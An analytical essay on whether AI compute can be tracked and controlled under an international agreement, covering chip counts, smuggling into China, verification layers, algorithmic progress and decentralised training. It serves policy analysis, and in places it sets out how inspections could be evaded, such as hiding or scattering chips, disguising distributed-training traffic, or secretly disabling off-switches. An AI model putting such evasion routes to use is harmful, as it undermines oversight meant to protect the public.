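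*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, discusses whether every policy has a "breakdown point", a size of training run too small to police. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no such point for stopping people from acquiring chips outside an agreement. Evasion gets easier as the number of chips needed falls, but control does not suddenly fail at any particular number. Governments can therefore choose how much protection they want, and each reduction in the limit brings more owners under the rules.

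Central control would bring all exempt compute under regulation, but a lower threshold would also reduce the amount that is exempt. Neither measure would by itself address hidden chips, because a smuggler can hide a server from a world authority as easily as from a registry.

The reply is therefore a good argument for covering more chips and inspecting them more strictly, but a weaker one for giving a single body the power to distribute them. It justifies that power mainly if the danger comes from how people run AI as well as from the models they train, as some supporters of common ownership argue. Someone would then have to limit how much AI each country runs, but governments could try agreeing on national quotas before letting one body choose among individual users.

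## Whether all the chips could be found and tracked

National quotas and all other limits on compute would work only if someone knew how many chips each country had. Inspectors would have to find the chips that companies have already sold, track new ones from the factory, and check what all of them are used for. Tracking new chips would be easiest because so few companies make them. Older chips would be harder to find because they have had years to change hands, and much of the technology for checking how chips are used does not exist yet.

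### How many chips there are, and who has them

The count of 15 million H100-equivalents from early 2026 is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the stock tripled that year.

A reasonable estimate for the stock in mid-2026 is 32 million H100-equivalents, up from about 20 million at the end of 2025. Voronoi's figures imply that chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend, the first half of 2026 would have added nearly 13 million, for a total of about 33 million. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch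 AI's estimate that the stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Working back from 20 million to the mid-2025 stock and multiplying that by 2.6 gives about 31 million. Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's estimates.

Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held the most, followed by Microsoft with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon with roughly 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. An authority could therefore account for more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by auditing these five companies.

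Much less is known about the remainder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to "Other" customers because nobody has published a full breakdown. It also tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. An American company's chips may be in Malaysia, and a Chinese company may rent chips in the United States or Malaysia.

Customs records are the best evidence of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave similar shares of 75 and 15 per cent, but only for the large clusters in its dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing is public.

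Estimates of China's total AI computing power vary more than twofold. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates the total at about 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk checked this figure by estimating how much compute China's AI services need, and again got 2.8 million. The match adds only limited support because the second estimate depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It starts from a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, and it acknowledges that nobody can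 know the answer within a tight range.

### Finding the chips already sold

In principle, finding the missing chips is simple accounting:

undeclared chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips that inspectors have seen destroyed

Even a small percentage error in the world's chip total amounts to many chips. Plan A aims to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. To confirm that from the accounts, inspectors would need to know the total to within about 480,000 out of 32 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of two. Epoch AI has to work from earnings reports and press coverage, so inspectors with access to the chipmakers' books could do far better, at least for the number of chips sold.

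Inspectors would have more trouble tracing chips after the chipmaker sold them. A chipmaker often delivers to a company that assembles servers and sells them to someone else, so the chipmaker's books may not name the final owner. Some of the chips have also broken down. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its estimate, since most chips are too new for retirements to matter much, but an inspector would have to decide whether to believe each owner who claimed to have scrapped a server.

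Physical searches use mature methods, but they are much better at finding a site that needs hundreds of megawatts than a room with a few dozen servers. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which outsiders compiled from public information, still covers less than half of the estimated world stock. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, as well as informants and intercepted messages, and governments can demand electricity records from their own power companies.

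### What chip smuggling shows

The American effort to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China is the best real test of whether a government can track chips, and it has gone badly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss.

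Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. It subtracts some to allow for reports that may be wrong and chips that never reached China, then scales up the result, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is reported, to get around 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each seems to handle, which gives around 700,000.

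Earlier estimates were similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are hardly independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. All three also depend on guesses about what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's guesses range from 10 to 80 per cent.

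An international agreement should track chips better than American export controls have. Its inspectors would have the right to search data centres in China, which American officials have not had. Many of the chips smuggled into China are also missing only from American records. Selling them is legal there, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to, and under a joint agreement it would have to declare them.

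The uncertainty would still make a false declaration hard to detect. Suppose that China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is well within Epoch AI's range. If the true total were 1 million, which is also within the range, the declaration would omit half a million chips. American inspectors could not tell these cases apart from the smuggling estimates alone, so they would need Chinese sales records or a defector.

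### Following new chips from the factory

An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent, by value, of the world's supply of this memory and of the main type of packaging in 2025. If the memory makers shipped enough stacks for 1.1 million chips and the designers reported only 1 million, someone would have to account for the other 100,000, though faulty parts might explain some of the difference.

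Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* makes a rough check of chip sales by converting them into the parts they require and comparing the result with estimates of supply. An authority could repeat this check with the companies' own records, station inspectors at the packaging plants, and record each chip's serial number as it left. This is the method of tracking compute that is closest to ready.

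Rapid growth also makes the old chips less important. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a registry begins will make up at most 38 per cent of the total after one year and 15 per cent after two. If 3 per cent of today's 32 million chips stayed hidden, they would be less than half a per cent of the world's stock two years later, and many would be wearing out.

As hidden chips become a smaller share of all chips, this helps Plan A much more than it helps the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft sets a fixed limit on training, which hidden chips could reach just as quickly however many legal chips there were.

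New chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in real networks take longer to cover that distance, so the limit is loose and could place a chip in a region but not in a building. A chip that doesn't answer might be in the wrong country or just switched off. The check also works only if the owner can't copy the key, and it doesn't work on older chips without the feature.

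### China's own supply

This accounting requires the consent of the countries that make the chips, and China increasingly makes its own. According to Voronoi, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the shipments counted, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. But at that rate Huawei would take about seven months to make 300,000, the number Plan A would have missed worldwide at the end of 2025.

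Chinese sites remain small by American standards. A November 2026 report by Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The Horinger site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Chinese companies have the money to close some of the gap. Analysts at Bernstein expected Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026, according to *Weekly*.

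Tighter control gives China more reason to invest in making its own chips. A country that can buy good foreign chips cheaply has little use for worse domestic ones, but they start to seem worth having if a foreign official might cut off its supply next year. Each new restriction makes them more valuable, and domestic chipmakers also get customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

The history of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, fits this pattern. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of other AI chips in China, according to the Financial Times. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but by then China had its own objections, and it limited imports of the H20. Beijing may have had several motives,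 so this case is only suggestive, but it does show that buyers may not return after a restriction is lifted.

A world authority that could refuse compute to its members would give each of them a reason to make its own chips. Most could not build an advanced chip industry, but China could. Its chips would not pass through the Taiwanese and Korean factories where counting is easiest, so the authority's best source of information would become less complete.

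Chinese chip factories are still large and hard to hide, so inspectors could count their output if China let them in. The need for China's consent is a good argument for guaranteeing it a share of the world's compute, since a country with a secure supply has less to gain from building a separate one. It is also an argument against any plan to restrict China's supply first and try to inspect its factories later.

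### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have located a cluster still have to find out what it is running, ideally without seeing trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to do this. It draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

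| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
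| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computing done and check that the declared work accounts for it | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, if enough people know and someone is willing to talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but some people lie well |
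| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify an agreement on its own if fully developed. Using several would then protect well against the failure of any one. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice the failures would often be related. For example, a government that frightened its engineers out of reporting a violation would probably also frighten them into lying in interviews.

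The technical layers have a different weakness. Until there is much more research, people determined to cheat can probably get round them. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of these answers are still only proposals. So today's methods depend on people, and the more precise ones are not yet available.

Using power meters to check for undeclared computing requires precise measurement. Suppose a data centre has 700,000 H100-equivalents and its electricity use implies that they were all busy, but the operator's declared work accounts for only 95 per cent of that use. The missing 5 per cent might be a measurement error, or it might be 35,000 chips doing undeclared work, which is more than enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in a month.

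To check the declared work itself, inspectors could record the data going into and out of the chips, choose some of it at random, and run the same calculations again on a separate computer. If the outputs matched, the operator had probably run the program it claimed. They would not have to repeat very much. If one calculation in every thousand were false, the chance that *n* random checks would find at least one is

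1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95 per cent after about 3,000 checks. For a data centre handling millions of requests a day, that is a tiny sample.

If the inspectors own the computer that repeats the work, they can see exactly which program it runs, but the chip owner has to worry that trade secrets and customers' conversations will leak. If it belongs to the chip owner, the inspectors can't be sure what it is running. Plan A has no finished solution to this problem.

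Inspectors might eventually be able to check computations using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private data inside it. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took more than a million times as much computation as the work it covered. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a few random samples of the work, but it remains unclear whether that would make the method practical for large models.

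### Telling training from inference

Plan A also has to stop companies from secretly training models on chips that are supposed to be running finished ones. One proposal is to remove the fast links between racks of chips and limit the data that each rack can exchange with the rest of the data centre. This would hinder training, which normally requires racks to keep exchanging huge updates to the model, but still allow users' questions and the model's answers through, because they contain little data.

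A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours, whereas in ordinary training the racks exchange an update every few seconds. Training methods that compress the updates and send them less often could reduce the resulting slowdown to perhaps tenfold, although the published example involved a far smaller model and only about 20 groups of chips.

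The slowdown needed depends on how many chips are hidden. If 1.5 per cent of the world's chips are undeclared, a cheat can already use those without restriction. Slowing secret training on all the declared chips by a factor of 67 (1 divided by 0.015) would reduce it to the same level, and slowing it further would achieve little. At 0.1 per cent, the most optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, the factor rises to 1,000. A tenfold slowdown is too small in either case.

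Inspectors could combine the limit with regular wiping of each rack's memory, so that a secret training run kept losing its progress. The wipes would have to happen more than once a day to be useful. In an initial test, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours, which would leave no time for work between wipes, and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping long-term storage outside the racks might cut the wiping time to under an hour, but this needs testing.

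Baker and colleagues also warn that unrestrained verification can leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They are particularly cautious about devices that can punish violations as well as monitor use, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. A central authority would be tempted to combine monitoring and enforcement, because a chip that reports a forbidden use could just as easily block it.

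### What the undeclared chips could do

Take an illustrative stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.5 per cent, or 300,000, are undeclared. Assume that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, achieves 40 per cent of that, and runs for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. If they worked together as one system, they would perform

300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

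The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The undeclared chips could match that in 48 days. If the total stock were 32 million chips, the undeclared 1.5 per cent would be 480,000 chips, which could match it in 30 days.

| Undeclared chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
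| 0.1% of 20 million | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| 0.1% of 32 million | 32,000 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 15 months |
| 1.5% of 20 million | 300,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 48 days |
| 1.5% of 32 million | 480,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 30 days |
| Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 22 days |

GPT-6 Astra probably took more compute than Grok 4. If it needed roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, the 300,000 chips would take a little over three months to do that much computation, and the 480,000 would take about two. So a regime that found 98.5 per cent of the world's chips could still miss enough to train a leading model, if someone could bring the missing ones together.

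Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. The largest data centre in the world was that size as recently as June 2025, according to Epoch AI. That site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has since grown to the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, with a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, a site with the equivalent of 300,000 would need around 470 megawatts, about a quarter of the power that all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025.

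Scattered chips would be harder to find and much less useful for training. Chips training the same model have to keep exchanging updates, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting. Chips of different types and ages would also tend to run at the pace of the slowest, and their owners could not easily replace the ones that broke. More likely, the 300,000 chips would belong to many unconnected people with no wish to train anything together. The calculation gives an upper limit on what the chips could do, and the real figure could be far lower.

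Scattering the chips matters much less for inference, because separate copies of a finished model don't have to exchange data with each other. If each copy took 30 chips, 300,000 chips could run 10,000 copies of a stolen model in almost as many places, with each copy handling many tasks at once.

H100-equivalents may understate what newer chips can do in inference, because the unit ignores memory and the links between chips. On Epoch AI's new index for inference, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, while its advantage in raw operations is much smaller. The index is rough, since a GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed in a test with a real model. Even so, an authority that wanted to control inference as well as training would have to count memory and connections too, and worry about hidden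 groups of chips far too small to train anything important.

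## How long controlling chips would control AI

The number of chips needed to train an important AI system falls over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, which is known as algorithmic progress. A limit that prevents a dangerous training run today might therefore be too high to prevent an equivalent one a few years later. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, with the requirement halving every 16 months. Language models have probably improved faster, but estimates of how much faster differ enormously.

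### Three estimates of the rate

The most quoted estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. The paper starts with a standard formula for how a model's errors fall as the model and its training data grow. It then assumes that better methods make a given model size and amount of data count for more each year, and uses published results to estimate how much more. The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant and, in recent models, teaches it to reason at length.

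Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They used 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they needed models that shared a training method and differed only in size. They had 12, from three versions of Meta's Llama. Once they had *k*, they could work out *b* for each leading model and see how fast it rose. With an average *k* of 0.168 and a rise in *b* of 0.297 a year, the compute requirement falls each year by a factor of

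e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer is very sensitive to *k*. The original Llama and Llama 2 imply annual factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of about a dozen capability levels, he looked up the least compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median level gives 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. A critic in the comments pointed out that individual results in Scher's tables ranged from about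 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Scher agrees that nobody should trust the exact figures. His own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. He and the critic still made similar predictions about a capability that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model had reached in September 2025. Scher predicted that the compute required would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

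Scher's rate is higher partly because he measured catching up, which means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Scher also scored recent models at their highest reasoning effort, so some of the apparent saving in training computation comes from using more computation at inference. Newer models may also do well on benchmarks partly because their developers optimized for the benchmarks.

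Most other estimates are nearer the bottom of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and estimates 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence shoddy.

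The rate of progress to assume when judging a limit on chips depends on when the limit begins. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, others can learn from it, so Scher's faster rate is the better guide. If the limit begins early enough to prevent the first such model, anyone who broke the limit would have none to learn from and would probably progress more slowly.

### From sixteen chips to one

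The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If compute requirements fall by a constant factor each year, the time until one chip can do what 16 do now is

years = log(16) ÷ log(annual factor).

At 3 times a year this comes to about 2.5 years, and at 6 times a year to about 1.5 years. The table also shows when the same job would fit on a home computer, assuming for illustration that it has a tenth of an H100's computing power. The last column starts from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough guess used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, and shows when the same capability would need only 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would let anyone do a training run of that size without permission, and 16 H100s could finish it in about 18 days.

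| Annual factor | Work of 16 H100s fits on one | Fits on a home computer | Astra's capability for 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| 16 | 1 year | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 | 8 months | 15 months | 2.8 years |

These calculations assume that progress continues at the same rate, that one chip has enough memory for the job, and that nobody restricts research. They leave out improvements in chips, which give buyers about 1.3 times as much compute for their money each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). With those improvements included, the cost of a job that needs 16 chips today would fall to the present price of one chip in about two years instead of 2.5.

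The shakiest assumption is that small clusters benefit as much from algorithmic progress as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress depends on scale in this way, much of the measured improvement came from companies building bigger models, and someone with 16 chips would gain less than the table suggests. But these experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 16 H100s can do ten thousand times that in 18 days, so it is unclear whether 16 chips are too few to get the full benefit.

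More direct evidence that small training runs have improved quickly comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. In January 2023, a major developer needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to score 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Within little more than two years, this had fallen 50-fold, to about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the larger run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but the smaller one could go ahead without approval. The example shows how quickly the computing needed for a capability can fall below a threshold, but 15 per cent is a low score, so it does not show that this has happened with a dangerous capability.

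For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to the amount of compute used. The compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while the methods that all developers shared became only 7.5 times as efficient.

An authority that controlled the chips could therefore decide for a long time who had the best AI, but it would lose control over any particular capability within a few years. That would suit a government that mainly fears falling behind a rival. It would be much less useful against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because that model is just as dangerous when better models exist, unless the better models also provide a defence.

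A strict limit might also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if progress depends on scale, capabilities would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing. But it adds that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Someone evading the limit with a few chips would need the same methods.

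The authority could respond by lowering its limit as methods improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if methods became 3 times more efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. It concludes that inspectors must either keep expanding the amount of compute they monitor or monitor a lot from the beginning. As the limit fell, it would reach small clusters, then single AI chips, then gaming cards, then ordinary computers. A body set up to control all AI chips would eventually have to control all compute, including the hundreds of thousands of ordinary chips that factories make for every data-centre AI chip. *The Closing Window* suggests that control through compute would probably stop being feasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

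### Training without a large data centre

Cheats could also spread a training run across chips in many places. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1 per cent of the size of a frontier model's, and even that used proper AI chips rather than home computers. If "frontier" means Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then 0.1 per cent is 5 × 10²³, which would need approval under the MIRI draft but would not be illegal. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, that progress alone would let a decentralised run of the same size match today's best models in about six years. At 6 times a year, it would take about four.

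Methods for efficient distributed training are still improving. *The Closing Window* cites several papers on them from 2026, by leading AI companies and smaller groups. One of the new methods, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets a single training run use different kinds of chip and continue when some fail. Mismatched chips and chip failures were two of the main reasons for thinking that scattered smuggled chips would be of little use.

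Some AI training work is also easy to spread across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers training a model with 72 trillion parameters across distant sites, which it treats as a worst case. In practice, much of the compute would go to generating artificial training data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The attempts can run separately. A secret project could therefore do part of its work in dozens of small rooms and the rest at one main site, which would then be smaller and harder to find.

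Home computers and phones are a more distant threat. A small chip contributes much less to a training run than its raw speed suggests, because it has little memory and a slow connection to other chips. Plan A therefore estimates that training one frontier model would take as much as 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices. At present growth rates, the total power of consumer devices would not double until the mid-2030s, although an economic boom driven by AI could make this happen sooner.

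Better algorithms could matter far more than extra phones. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years matching a current frontier model would take 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of today's devices instead of 5 to 10 per cent. The best legal models would also be much better by then, so a secret network of phones would still be far behind. The estimate is therefore reassuring if the concern is a race between great powers, but less so if the concern is a capability that is dangerous whoever has it.

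*The Closing Window* lists ways to make decentralised training harder. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed in each, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that a distributed run produces. Skilled cheats might disguise the traffic, so intelligence agencies would probably have to help detect it.

### Running models, and models that do research

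A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a handful of them, and the files for the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips. *The Closing Window* therefore says it may be infeasible for a country to prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, even if it has. Once such a model exists, governments have to watch small clusters as well as large ones and know which models are running on them.

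A training threshold would miss gains from inference, which may be large. In its review, Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, brought roughly a 10-fold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. But if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time or in very many copies, it will need a large data centre, where inspectors will probably already be present. Control of chips would therefore still limit the scale at which people can use AI, even after it stopped limiting which models they can use.

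AI systems that do AI research could make all the rates in the table too low. In Gan's model of the US and China, research speeds up as AI becomes more capable. By the time AI surpasses the best human experts, research goes ten times as fast on the same compute as it did when AI had just automated coding. At full speed, development takes about 15 months to get halfway from the earlier stage to the later one, and 3 months to go the rest of the way. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how a limit that looked safe for years could fail in a few months.

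Limited access to chips might slow such research, since new methods have to be tested on them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this kind of bottleneck makes runaway progress less likely than he used to believe. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance that methods will become 100,000 times as efficient in a single year once AI automates the research. On the assumptions in the table, 16 chips would then be enough to reach Astra's capability.

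This strengthens the case for controlling inference too, and for allocating compute. A cap on training would not stop a company from running a million AI researchers on its legal chips, but a body that allocated all compute could refuse to supply the chips. The body would need to know how the chips would be used, though, and a company could describe its AI researchers as programmers working on something else.

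### Slowing the research or using the time

One response is to restrict the research itself, as the MIRI draft would. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. For 20 years to pass before one chip could do the work that first took 16, the restrictions would have to slow algorithmic progress to about 15 per cent a year, compared with 200 per cent at the lowest of the three estimates. Limits on chips would help by making large experiments impossible, and a secret programme would be easier to notice because few people can do the work.

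Barnett acknowledges that enforcement would be hard. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of secret laboratories too. A country with no secret laboratories would still have to prove that it had none. Interviewing human researchers would achieve little once AI could do the research.

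Research may also be difficult to define. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Companies that supply such data are large businesses, and one of them, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A ban on new algorithms would not cover their work, and extending it to better data would affect many people who do not think of themselves as AI researchers, including experts who write exercises used to train models.

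A reader of Plan A raised a different worry, that a secret project might discover a radically better design, perhaps one closer to the human brain. A commenter on Zvi's review replied that such sudden jumps, at far less compute than the leading models use, have been rare. Their rarity is a fair reason not to expect one in any given year, but researchers would have many chances to find one during a treaty meant to last for decades.

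The other response is to accept that control of chips will weaken and to use the time it provides for safety work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal with this purpose. Limits on chips then have to last only until the safety work is finished. If that work succeeds, it matters much less that someone can eventually train a powerful model at home, because trusted AI systems could help deal with it.

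Plan A's openness is a problem here because a secret project could also read the published research. Suppose that 32,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the present total, stay hidden. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years those chips could do what would take nearly 8 million chips with today's methods. Plan A relies on the legal projects staying ahead, and they might well do so. But the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain about them. The hardwired pause would have the same problem, since better methods would make any hidden training chips more useful until they wore out.

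Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the legal projects are the greater concern, because by the end both countries would hold huge stocks of chips and millions of AI systems at the level of human experts. A country that broke the agreement might gain a decisive advantage so quickly that destroying its data centres even a few days late would be fatal. It could secretly disable the off-switches in advance and fly in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres abroad and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the agreement, but neither measure would reduce the stock of chips.

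Delaying AI by controlling chips is also most useful when governments know how long the delay will last. Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return, because nobody can say in advance how many uncontrolled chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He therefore recommends acting early, starting with cheap measures such as tracking chips and keeping their supply chain concentrated. But a deadline that nobody can identify can be used to justify almost any restriction at almost any time. Estimates of progress range from 2-fold to 200-fold a year, so a government could find a figure to support either waiting or acting at once.

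## Whether one body could allocate compute well

Even if a central authority could find and track all the chips, it would still have to decide who gets them. Chips are scarce in 2026, so it could not approve every harmless request, and each approval would mean turning somebody else away.

### The chip shortage

Electricity was the main limit on new AI data centres in 2024 and 2025. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), the main limit is now chips. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory is also scarce. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and analysts expect this to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. Renting an H100 now costs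 more than it did several years ago, although chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear.

Private companies already make many of the choices that a central authority would take over. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. It reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. When sales of the H200 chip to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia switched the factory capacity to newer chips for American customers.

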